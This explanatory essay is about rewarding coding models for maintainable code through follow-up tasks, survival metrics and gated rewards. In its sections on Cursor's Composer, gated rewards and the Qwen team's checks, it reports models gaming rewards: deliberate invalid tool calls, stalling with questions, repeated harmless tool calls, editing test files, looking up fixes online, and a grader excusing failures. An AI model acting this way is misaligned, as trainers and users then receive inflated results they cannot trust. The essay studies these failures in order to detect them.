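Instruction files mostly give practical advice, but *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) tested documents about design. For each of 29 Python libraries, a language model read a map of the library's dependencies and its supporting files, then wrote a statement of what users wanted, a list of requirements and a description of the architecture. A coding agent then rebuilt the library from scratch, using either the statement of what users wanted or all three documents. In both cases, it also had a description of the required interface and some of the tests.

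The extra documents did not significantly change the new programs' behaviour, with pass rates of 33.7% and 35.8% on the held-out tests. But they made the programs' module structure closer to the original's, raising a similarity score from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

So the documents described parts of the design that the tests did not cover. A trainer who scored the documents by test results would have given them no credit for this. But similarity to the original is valuable only if the original structure was good, and nobody asked a successor to extend the rebuilt libraries.

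### Complexity in projects with and without instructions

Instructions might also affect code quality over months of work, which the single-task trials would miss. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used 441 private company projects to develop a way to classify projects by their AI instructions and settings. They then classified 509 open-source projects that had adopted coding agents and compared each group with similar projects that had not.

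The clearest comparison covers projects that used agents as their first AI tool. Cognitive complexity rose by 53% in projects without files containing instructions or settings for AI tools, and by 27% in projects with them. Static analysis warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. The amount of new code doesn't explain the difference, because the projects with these files added more lines.

Better-organised teams may be more likely to write instructions, and may also review code more strictly or use stronger models. Only 3.8% of the agent-first projects with these files had one before they adopted agents, so some teams may have written theirs in response to problems, which would make the files look less helpful than they are.

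The gap could also be due to chance. On the study's logarithmic scale, the estimates are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 1.3 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. The study gives a good reason to run a trial that randomly assigns instructions to projects, but it can't show that a few pages of text halve the growth in complexity.

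### Text that gives away the answer

A reader may succeed because the text explains the problem or because it contains the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) makes this distinction for models that read each other's reasoning, and adds that some readers would have succeeded without reading it.

Qu and colleagues used three safeguards to keep hints from giving away the answer. They told the model writing the hints not to reveal the solution, had another model check the hints for answers, and tested the initial hints by giving them to a solver that couldn't see the problem. If the solver got the answer right in any of 16 attempts, the hint revealed too much.

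Another check, used in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), is to give a weaker model growing portions of a reasoning trace and record its accuracy at each stage. A sudden jump in accuracy probably means the text states the answer at that point, while a steady rise probably means each step contributes something. This check suits a chain of reasoning better than a design note, in which one sentence may rightly matter more than all the others.

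For a program, the answer is the finished change. An author who hasn't seen the follow-up task can't copy that change into the note, but can learn to guess it. If many of the trainer's tasks add a delivery region, the author may start putting ready-made code for a new region into every note. Out of ten tasks, that code might take one from certain failure to certain success and not help with the other nine. A real explanation might raise the chance of success on all ten by 10 percentage points. Both notes would earn an average reward of 0.1 per task. To favour the explanation, the trainer can limit how much reward a note earns from any one task and use a wide range of tasks.

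The difference between answering one request and explaining how the program works is not always clear. "To add a region, add an entry to the table" does both. A trainer shouldn't ban such sentences, but should avoid rewarding notes that contain nothing else.

### Text that suits only one reader

A note may also help only the reader used in training. An author and a reader that train together could develop a private shorthand. Cetin and colleagues' K term could encourage something similar, because it rewards text that is natural for one particular student.

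So far, texts written for one reader have helped other readers fairly well. Solutions written for a small verifier became easier for people to check, explanations tuned to a small student taught a larger one, and hints for a small solver helped o4-mini. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), partial reasoning helped other models most when they came from the same family as the model that wrote it. But even a 0.6-billion-parameter model could use the very different reasoning of a 20-billion-parameter model from another family.

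None of these tests involved notes about a program, so a trainer should still test both the notes and the code on models from other families and occasionally on people.

Readers also differ in how much explanation they need. A detailed note may help a weak model succeed but only slow down a strong one. Similarly, instruction files made agents more expensive to run without making them more successful. A reward that counts the reader's effort as well as its success would discourage notes that explain the obvious.

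### What this means for Naur's claim

These experiments do not refute Naur's view that nobody can write down a program's theory in full. Hints and explanations can pass on useful knowledge, but the training experiments used problems that a reader can solve in one sitting. The rebuilt libraries show that documents can convey part of a program's structure, but not that the agent could justify that structure or extend it well.

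The weak results from instruction files are not strong support for Naur either. Most of these files list commands and conventions rather than set out a theory, and their overviews describe where things are but not why they are there. The agents could also read the code, so a note could help only with what they would otherwise have missed.

A better test would have successors make difficult changes that depend on the reasons behind a design. One group would get only the code, a second would also get notes written to explain those reasons, and a third would get the code and notes and be able to question the author, as group B could question group A. If the third group did much better than the second even after the author had trained on this reward, the notes would still be missing some of the theory. If the two groups did equally well, the notes would be enough for those changes.

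## How to feed a late signal into training

A function or a note proves useful only when someone uses it in later work. By then its author has finished, and ordinary training would already have updated the model. To use the later result, a trainer has to find a source of later work, collect enough of it to outweigh chance, and decide which of the author's earlier choices deserve credit.

### Three sources of later work

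The later work can come from tasks that the trainer invents, from the history of real projects, or from people using the model.

Invented tasks are the easiest to control because the trainer can run them immediately, from identical copies of the frozen code, as often as the budget allows. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes feature deletion, which is one way to make them in bulk. An agent removes a feature from a working project and leaves the rest intact. The model in training has to write the feature again, and the project's own tests provide the reward. A trainer could build a chain by deleting two related features, then having the author restore one and a successor restore the other.

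Deleting code can leave traces of the answer, though. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. A successor that recovered the answer this way would succeed no matter how badly the author had written the first feature.

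Project histories contain changes that people wanted, but old versions of a project are often hard to run. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by removing one past change from a recent version of the project. They keep the task only if its tests pass before the removal, fail after it, and pass again once the change is restored. They built 900 tasks from 1,130 pull requests, and sharing modern environments between tasks cut setup time by 58%. Four agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the rebuilt form.

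This works well for single tasks but less well for a delayed signal. A recent version already contains what the developers did next, so the author can often see from the surrounding code which changes are coming. *Learning to Commit* (2026) has the agent learn from changes made before a cutoff date and tests it on changes made after. A trainer who did the same with follow-up tasks would have to get the old versions running after all.

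Live use provides real requests and real successors, but the trainer can't rerun it. GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, while a user's request normally gets only one, so a good result may just mean the request was easy. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes most current use of this feedback as passive and offline, with developers extracting signals from old logs for the next round of training. Cursor's feedback loop is much faster.

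### How Cursor trains on user responses

Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, while people are using it:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model's weights.
4. Run the new version on a set of benchmarks to check that it has not become worse.
5. Release it and start again.

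The cycle takes about five hours. Because it is this short, the rewards measure nearly the same model that the update changes. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, so the team needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits by the improved version persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Jackson and colleagues give no margin of error and don't say how long an edit had to last. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, they say. By then the user has probably judged the edit but not built much on it, so this feedback is closer to a merge verdict than to modification success. Jackson and colleagues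 expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Unlike the function splitting that the same post mentions, both happened in training.

The first involved invalid calls to the tools Composer uses to read files and run commands. The team originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the failure then didn't count. The team fixed this by keeping those examples and treating the invalid calls as negative.

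In the second, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some requests do need a question, but the reward never penalised asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though the post doesn't give the new formula.

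In both cases, the model gained by making a result go missing. Delayed signals create many opportunities for this, because a follow-up may time out, a user may abandon the project, or the first version may not run. A trainer has to decide in advance what reward to give for each kind of missing result, and leaving them all out is risky.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model at the Chinese company Tencent on users' corrections themselves, using the code that users finally left in place. Their system records the text on either side of the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. When the user moves on, the system takes the code that is now between those two pieces of text, and another model trims it to a suitable length. The completion model then learns to produce that code directly. Users accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%.

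A correction gives the model more information than a score does, because it contains the code that the user wanted. But the user may have moved on after a few seconds, so the correction provides little evidence of how well the code will handle later changes. Some of the gain may also come from the trimming, which is meant to produce suggestions that a user can check in seconds.

### Whether surviving code is good code

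A trainer willing to wait longer could reward code for lasting months. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. They tracked each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025. By then, 28.0% of the lines from coding agents and 34.5% of the lines from people had been changed or deleted.

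The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the two kinds of line change within the same project, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given time an agent's surviving line was about 17% less likely to change. This estimate weights every pull request equally. If every line counts equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominate and the ratio is 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the difference could be due to chance.

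The gap also took time to appear, with a ratio of 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days. Basing the reward on edits made within an hour, or even two weeks, would have missed it. But waiting 90 days would make the reward badly out of date, because Cursor could release 432 new versions in that time at one every five hours.

Even a large difference in survival would not show that the agents had written better code. Code may last because it works, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it. Rahman and colleagues warn that stable code may lie in parts of a project that rarely change. When they adjusted for each file's history, the difference shrank by about a quarter. They found no sign that agents' code contained more hidden bugs. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed it, compared with 32.5% for human code. But for both kinds of code, the largest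 group of changes was improvements and new features, which are not evidence against the original author.

The shipping calculators show how survival can mislead. When the shop raises the island supplement, one of the six lines in the rule-based version changes, compared with three of the twelve in the tangled version, so the better structure has the higher survival rate, 83% to 75%. If the shop never changes its prices, every line of both versions survives. But if a developer is afraid to edit the tangled version and adds a special case in front of it, all twelve of its lines survive, and it scores higher than the rule-based version because it was hard to change.

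A follow-up task avoids most of this problem because it guarantees that someone tries to change the code. In live use, a trainer could count code's survival only when a later request clearly concerned that code. The trainer would still have to distinguish sensible extensions from changes that work around code nobody understood.

### How many follow-up runs a comparison needs

Follow-up tasks have a different problem, which is noise. The earlier estimate, that telling a 50% success rate from a 45% one takes about 800 runs on each version, comes from the standard error of the measured difference. With n runs on each version and success near 50%, this is

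SE = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

For the 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, SE has to be 0.025, so

n = 0.5 / 0.025² = 800

Even with that many runs, the measured gap would fall below two standard errors by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of exceeding that threshold would take about 1,600 runs on each version. Larger gaps need far fewer runs. The two shipping calculators had success rates of 70% and 40%, and about 20 runs on each would be enough for that gap to reach two standard errors.

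Running 800 follow-ups for every attempt is impractical during training, but it's also unnecessary. With only ten per version, the version with the true rate of 50% gets the higher score 50% of the time, ties 17% of the time, and loses 33% of the time. Any single reward is unreliable, but the better version still wins more often than it loses. If the same habit makes a 5-point difference in 80 programs, ten runs on each version of each program give 800 runs with the habit and 800 without it. Training combines many small updates, so the random errors tend to cancel and the effect of the shared habit remains, even if the trainer never knows which version of a particular program was better.

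This works only for random errors. If the successor does better with long function names or with code from its own model family, every comparison is biased toward such code, and more runs make the result more consistent without removing the bias.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Before the Rollout Ends* that models can learn from unreliable rewards. They stopped attempts at coding tasks partway through and had a language model score the unfinished work against a task-specific checklist. The scores agreed with the final test results on only about 60 to 65% of pairs of attempts. Even so, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on these scores solved 51.6% of test tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on completed attempts, and used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. That saving doesn't account for the earlier work of building the checklists from finished attempts.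 The method also discarded groups of attempts whose scores barely differed, which removed some of the noisiest comparisons.

Follow-up tasks increase the compute needed for training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a training run with 1,700 tasks. Eight attempts at each task would total 13,600. If half of them pass their tests and each passing attempt gets ten follow-up tasks, successors have to make 68,000 more attempts, bringing the total to six times the original number. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, the average in one software engineering experiment, the follow-ups would take about 9 billion tokens.

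With two follow-ups per passing attempt, the total number of runs only doubles, but each reward is noisier. A trainer can also use a smaller model as the successor, or skip the follow-ups when only one attempt in a group passes, since there is no other working version to compare it with. Waiting for the slowest successor delays training, but if training continues in the meantime, the rewards are for code written by an older version of the author.

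### Which decision earned the reward

Even a precise measurement doesn't show which of the author's decisions mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem, called credit assignment. Agents' attempts are often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens long, and GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit.

Zhang explains when a trainer can measure one step's contribution without bias. The trainer restores the exact state before the step, takes the step in one copy and an alternative in another, and lets both continue under the same conditions. The difference in final reward, averaged over many repetitions, is the value of the step relative to the alternative. Software suits this method because a trainer can copy a whole project exactly. For example, a trainer can freeze two versions of a program and give both to the same successor.

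Logs of past work are much weaker evidence. Suppose an author writes a helper function in every large project and in no small one, the log doesn't record project size, and every follow-up task succeeds. The helper may have been essential in the large projects, or it may have made no difference there and would have caused failures in the small ones. The log would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it even whether writing helpers is good or bad on average.

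The simplest way to assign credit is to give the author and the successor the same reward, based on the final result. Suppose four attempts at the shipping calculator pass the original tests, two with the rule-based version and two with the tangled one. Each attempt then goes through one follow-up task, and the author and successor both receive 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Alternatively, the trainer can reward the author separately, using a frozen successor's success rate over ten follow-up runs.

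| Attempt | Version | Single follow-up | Advantage, whole chain | Success over ten runs | Advantage, author paid separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rule-based | succeeds | +0.50 | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| B | Rule-based | fails | −0.50 | 0.7 | +0.15 |
| C | Tangled | succeeds | +0.50 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| D | Tangled | fails | −0.50 | 0.4 | −0.15 |

In this group, the model learns nothing about structure from the whole-chain reward, because the reward depends entirely on luck in the follow-up. Over many groups, the rule-based version would still earn more reward on average, since its follow-ups succeed more often. The separate reward achieves the same result with fewer groups but needs ten times as many follow-up runs.

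Longer chains make the whole-chain reward less useful. If an agent succeeds at each of three tasks 37% of the time, it completes all three in about 5% of attempts. At that rate, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no successes and so give no signal. A trainer can reduce this problem by giving partial credit for each task, or by using a chain reward like SAGE's, which adds a bonus to the first task's reward when it helps the second succeed.

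Rewarding the earlier work separately also requires evidence that it contributed. *CODESKILL* rewards written advice for helping a frozen model only if the model's behaviour shows that it used the advice. Otherwise, advice that the model ignored could earn a reward by luck.

Another option is gating, in which one reward counts only if another has reached a threshold. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called G-RA on software tasks. The final reward was 10 for a patch that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for submitting nothing. The agent could also earn up to 0.4 at each step for correct formatting, a working tool call and a suitable choice of tool.

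When the researchers added these rewards together, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to keep making harmless tool calls, such as repeated text searches, until it ran out of turns. With 15 turns, this could earn 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, more than submitting a failed patch after a few steps. The share of tasks in which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%. Under G-RA, the step rewards counted only if the agent submitted a non-empty patch. The share of tasks with a submission rose to 93.8%, then fell to 80.6% with further training.

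The gate prevented the collapse but did not make the model better at fixing software. The model solved 0.2% of the issues, or one in 500, both before and after training. The paper also reports that the "modification rate" rose from 19.6% to 23.8%, but this is the share of attempts in which the agent changed the project at all. It does not measure how well successors could modify the project.

G-RA makes early rewards depend on the final result. A reward such as r(1 + 0.5m) does the reverse, because the later signal, m, counts only if the original code passes its tests. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest choosing a threshold that the model can reach. When step rewards counted only for solved issues, the model almost never received them, and it improved more slowly than when they required only a submission.

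None of these rewards shows the model where in a long attempt it went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added local text feedback:

1. Find a turn in which the model could have done better, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
2. Insert a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools.
3. Record how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. The model with the hint acts as the teacher.
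4. Train the model without the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only.

The usual reward still applies to the whole attempt, so a single failed call among hundreds barely changes it, whereas the hint targets the mistake directly. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, but the announcement doesn't compare results with and without it.

A trainer could use the same method after a failed follow-up. If a successor fails because the author copied a function instead of calling it, the trainer would put the hint in the turn where the author copied it. Finding that turn is hard. In the CodeThread experiment, a language model traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to a difference in the earlier code, so many hints would be based on guesses.

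### Predicting the result instead of waiting

If a model could predict how code will fare, the trainer would not have to wait to find out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained such a model, called a critic, on logs from the coding agent OpenHands. They divided the logs into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the end of the agent's work on it. They measured survival as the share of a segment's code that remains in the final merged pull request, which covers a much shorter period than Rahman and colleagues' measure. Only 4% of the segments had enough information to calculate this share.

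To use the other 96%, the researchers had a language model label every segment for 24 features, such as misunderstanding the request or testing too little. They trained the critic to predict both these features and survival. Its AUC for survival was 0.69 (guessing gives 0.5), while a critic trained the same way to predict whether the pull request would merge reached 0.58. Without the 24 features, the AUCs were almost equal, at 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging.

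Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 and 0.48 on these real outcomes, no better than guessing. A critic trained only on invented follow-up tasks could fail in the same way, so it would need testing on real projects.

The researchers also used the critic to choose examples for training a coding model. The model solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on segments the critic chose, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had fully survived. The critic's gain over the untrained model is only six tasks out of 500. Choosing by actual survival did better, but survival may not be the whole reason, because every segment in that set contained code the agent had committed, while some random segments did not.

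A predictor can also learn the wrong thing. Rahman and colleagues predicted whether a file would change. Their AUC was 0.70 using the words in its code, but 0.78 using only its size and number of recent changes. A critic trained on such data would mostly learn which files change often. That matters less when GRPO compares attempts at the same task, since the attempts usually edit the same files, but it would distort rewards from live use.

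Economists face the same problem when they want to know the effect of a policy before its long-term results are in. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction of the late one:

surrogate index = expected long-term outcome, given the early results and the starting conditions

An index fitted to older data that include both early results and the long-term outcome can predict that outcome for a new experiment that has only early results. For software, suppose older projects show that a 10-point rise in success on the first follow-up predicts a 6-point rise in success on the tenth, and that a 10-point rise in duplicated code predicts a 4-point fall. If a new training method raises first-follow-up success by 5 points and duplication by 10, the index predicts a change of 3 − 4 = −1 point in success on the tenth follow-up, even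 though the method improved success on the first.

The index is right only if the early results capture the whole effect on the long-term outcome, which is called the surrogacy assumption. In a study of class sizes, the assumption fails if smaller classes improve pupils' later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. It also fails in the parse_crontab case, where an index built from the first two tasks would have given the agent's version and the developers' version the same score, because the missing `xrange` did no harm until the third task.

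The method also requires that the new experiment make a fair comparison and that early results predict late ones in the same way as in the older data. When these conditions hold, it can save a lot of time. Athey and colleagues applied the index to a job-training programme in California, and employment, earnings and benefit records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than with the long-term data.

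Technology companies make similar predictions about changes to their products. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with the results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the early predictions identified only 65 to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results showed were worth launching. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses when most changes have little effect.

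*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, but named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. For example, when Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. Good program structure may follow the same pattern, requiring extra effort at first and saving it later. If so, early results would be least reliable for the property the trainer wants to reward.

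Training adds a further problem because it directly optimizes whatever the predictor measures. In one expert's example, a company finds that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every 7 days, early activity rises but no longer predicts later activity. A coding model could similarly learn to prepare its code for the first follow-up and neglect later ones.

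Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate such a predictor without running some long experiments. For a coding model, this means regularly putting a random sample of programs through a full series of changes, comparing the results with the predictions, and retraining the predictor when its predictions become less accurate. The sample has to include programs by the newest version of the model, since that version is the most likely to have learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

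## How to combine the signals and detect gaming

A model can raise its score on any of the signals discussed so far without writing better code. Combining several signals into one reward can make this harder or easier, depending on how the trainer does it.

### Why every check is a proxy

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, explains that a trainer wants the model to do what the user intended, but a computer can only measure a proxy for that intention, such as a test result. The proxy differs from the intention from the start, partly because people often can't state all their requirements until they see a result that misses one. Training then widens the gap, because the model also learns to score well where the proxy is wrong.

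The Qwen team judges a check by three criteria:

- Scalability: whether a trainer can run it cheaply enough for training.
- Faithfulness: how much of the user's intention it captures.
- Robustness: whether it stays faithful on unusual inputs and against a model that is learning to beat it.

A good check is easy to run at scale, faithful to the intention behind the task, and hard to game, but most checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover only a small part of the intention. Language models acting as judges are also easy to run at scale and are more faithful than tests, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Expert review is faithful and hard to game but far too slow. Follow-up tasks seem more faithful than tests of the original task, but much harder to run at scale. No published run has trained a code-writing model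 against them, so nobody knows how hard they are to game.

The team tried four kinds of check in training:

| Check | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor that looks for cheating | Fixing issues in existing projects | Issues solved without flagged behaviour rose from 40.2% to 60.5% |
| A judge that watches a browser use the finished page | Web pages | Score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
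| Users' replies to the model | Everyday programming | Score on an internal benchmark was 28.1%, against 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning |
| An agent that inspects and tests the code | Building whole projects | Benchmark score was 23.5 after training on the agent's selection, against 21.6 for a random one |

In the first result, training with the monitor cut the share of attempts that passed the tests with the help of a flagged shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online, from 28.6% to 0.6%. This lowered the total pass rate from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a trainer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. But the team counted cheating with the same monitor it had used in training, so the model may also have learned some shortcuts that the monitor misses. To limit this, an agent regularly reviewed new attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's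 list.

The other checks had weaknesses too. When judges were given only code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code, so the team had a judge watch the page in use. The agent that inspected whole projects sometimes fixed the code before grading it, or excused failing tests. Using this agent to select training data also helped less than using more data. Training on every attempt that passed basic filters, about twice as many, brought the score to 24.8.

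The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so the checks have to improve too. It leaves open how to reward fixing the underlying cause over hiding the symptoms when both pass the tests. The two correct shipping calculators differ in this way, and the delayed signals are an attempt to measure that difference.

### A sum that prefers broken code

The obvious way to combine signals is to average them. Suppose the shop now delivers to four regions, and a trainer weights four scores equally: the test result, r; modification success, m; reuse, u, which is the share of follow-up tasks whose code calls one of the attempt's functions; and low erosion, 1 − E. This time the wrong version, which charges islanders nothing on large orders, consists of small helper functions that successors often call.

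| Version | r | m | u | 1 − E | Average | Advantage | r(1 + 0.5m) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.13 | 1.35 | +0.50 |
| Tangled | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.14 | 1.20 | +0.35 |
| Wrong, with helpers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.58 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.85 |

Averaging the scores makes training discourage a program that charges everyone correctly and slightly reinforce one that doesn't, because the incorrect program earns points for tidiness and reuse regardless of its answers. The earlier formula, r(1 + 0.5m), avoids this by making any bonus depend on correctness.

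The best evidence for a gate comes from training models to write fast programs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems with several rewards and tested it on new problems:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
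| Speed only | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Extra reward for speed, if correct | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Reward only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |

When the trainer added the two scores, fast but wrong programs still received some reward, and correctness fell by 11 points. Both gated rewards kept correctness about the same and produced more fast programs than adding the scores did.

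Multiplying the signals rather than adding them matters less when they favour the same solutions. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to tell human solutions from those of the model being trained, and uses its estimate that a solution is human as part of the reward. For bug fixing, multiplying this estimate by the test result worked about as well as adding it. The paper also used arithmetic puzzles that the model could pass by editing the test file. Adding let the model keep some reward for this cheating, while multiplying cut the reward to nearly zero once the second model recognised the trick. With multiplication, the model cheated on about 1% of answers, compared with over 96% when it was trained on the test result alone.

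With the formula r(1 + 0.5m), only r can bring the reward to zero, so a program that cheats its way past the tests still earns at least 1, even if no successor can extend it. With a plain product, r × m, that program would earn nothing, but so would correct code whenever the follow-up tasks were too hard. A separate monitor for cheating, like the Qwen team's, seems the better solution.

### What belongs in the gate

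The gate should cover earlier behaviour as well as the current request, since many later failures come from inherited bugs. Zeng and colleagues already score their benchmark this way, with most tests for a new step also checking earlier steps. When the task is to speed up a library, the score is c × v, where c is 1 only if the functions from both the current and earlier steps give correct results, and v is 1 only if the speed-up beats a reference solution's.

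A strict gate can be unfair, though. When a request deliberately changes old behaviour, the trainer has to remove the tests it makes obsolete, as Pan and colleagues did. The author may also start with code that already fails some tests. If the gate required every earlier test to pass, nearly all attempts on such code would score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. A fairer gate requires only that the author breaks nothing that worked at the start.

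Another objection is that a gate gives no guidance on hard tasks where every attempt fails. *RLPF* (2026) addresses this by giving failed programs small rewards that depend on how they fail, while ensuring that every correct program earns more than any failed one. The delayed signals can then apply only to correct programs.

With partial credit for correctness, a gate that opens at a fixed threshold can be unstable. In experiments on shortening models' answers, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that such gates performed worse than multiplication and made answers too short. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a gradual gate, in which a correctness score f multiplies the other rewards by

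f / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

This is 0 when f is 0, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 when f is 1. If the main score can only be 0 or 1, multiplying by it is the same as gating on it, so a trainer who uses pass-or-fail tests doesn't need anything more elaborate.

### Where to put the delayed signals

Modification success should be the main delayed term because it comes closest to Naur's third ability, modifying a program well, and because improving it requires a successor to do real work on the code. However, it is expensive and noisy to measure. Chambon and colleagues also had to deal with noise, in their case in program timings. When correct programs received a continuous score for speed, 24.3% of solutions were correct and in the fastest half, compared with 29.8% when they received a fixed bonus for passing a speed threshold. They think the continuous score let more of the timing noise into training. A trainer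 could try the same with follow-up tasks, giving a fixed bonus when successors do at least as well as they do on a reference version. But with only ten follow-ups, luck would often decide whether a program earned the bonus.

Reuse is cheap to measure once the follow-up tasks have run, so it would seem safe to include it with a small weight:

reward = r(1 + 0.5m + 0.05u)

Here a perfect reuse score adds no more to the reward than one extra success in ten follow-ups. But a trivial helper that every successor calls raises u from 0 to 1, which adds 0.05. A real improvement in structure that raises modification success by 5 percentage points, about the size of the gaps found between agents' and developers' code, adds only 0.025. The trivial helper is also easier to learn. Until a trainer has good checks against such helpers, it is safer to track reuse without rewarding it.

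Erosion is also safer to use as a monitor than as part of the reward. It barely predicted later failures, a model can lower it by splitting functions, and rewarding it would make it useless as an independent check on the training. It would have some advantages in the reward, because it is available immediately and could separate attempts that are otherwise equal.

Researchers have tested the gate in this combined reward, but for speed and style, not for maintainability. They have also tested a reuse bonus for small skills in simulated apps. The rest is a proposal, including all the reward's weights and using modification success to train an author.

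### An audit in five steps

A trainer can check whether a higher reward means better code by changing one part of the measurement at a time and using each changed version to test the model from before and after training. If changing one part removes the gain, the model has probably learned to exploit that part.

| Check | Failure it exposes | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use a successor from another model family | Conventions that only the same model can read | In games |
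| 2. Have people make a sample of the changes | Conventions that models share but people don't | On code written with AI help |
| 3. Take follow-up tasks from another source | Code built for guessed future tasks | Not for this purpose |
| 4. Measure quality with instruments the reward never used | Metric gaming | On rewards available at once |
| 5. Ask the model to explain and justify its design | Success without understanding | Not as an audit |

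The first check is cross-play, which pairs models from separate training runs. It comes from research on cooperative games, where it is the standard test for the private conventions that models often invent when they train together. *OvercookedV2* (2025) gives an example from a cooking game, in which one agent would put an ingredient on the middle counter as a message to its partner. Unfamiliar partners didn't understand the signal, and the agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes the same problem in the card game Hanabi. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends cross-play as an easy first test, because agents that can't cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with people.

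In code, a private convention might be a cryptic variable name that models from the author's family read correctly and other models don't. Suppose that during training, modification success rises from 50% to 70% with a successor from the author's family, but only from 45% to 47% with a successor from another family. Most of the gain would then be private to the author's family. The trainer should compare the gains rather than the final scores, because one family may simply be better at programming. Freezing the successor prevents the two models from developing a convention together, but the author can still learn the frozen model's habits.

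Two model families may still share habits that people find confusing, so some successors should be human. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* did not test people working on agents' code because that would have required many developers. An audit can use fewer by choosing the programs on which the model successors improved most. If people do no better on those programs than on ones from before training, the reward has improved something that helps only models. An audit with a few dozen people would detect only large differences.

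For the third check, the new tasks should differ in kind from the training tasks. If training mostly added delivery regions and weight bands, the audit might add charges for returns or remove free shipping. Code full of options for the expected changes would then lose its advantage. In the comparison with developers' code, agents' own code lowered success by 8.2 points on average for refactoring tasks but by only 4.1 for bug fixes, so an audit made up of bug fixes could miss a problem. Real project histories are a good source of new tasks if the requests make sense for any version of the program. Pan and colleagues had two outside reviewers check that no request prescribed the developers' implementation and that the hidden tests covered only the requested behavior.

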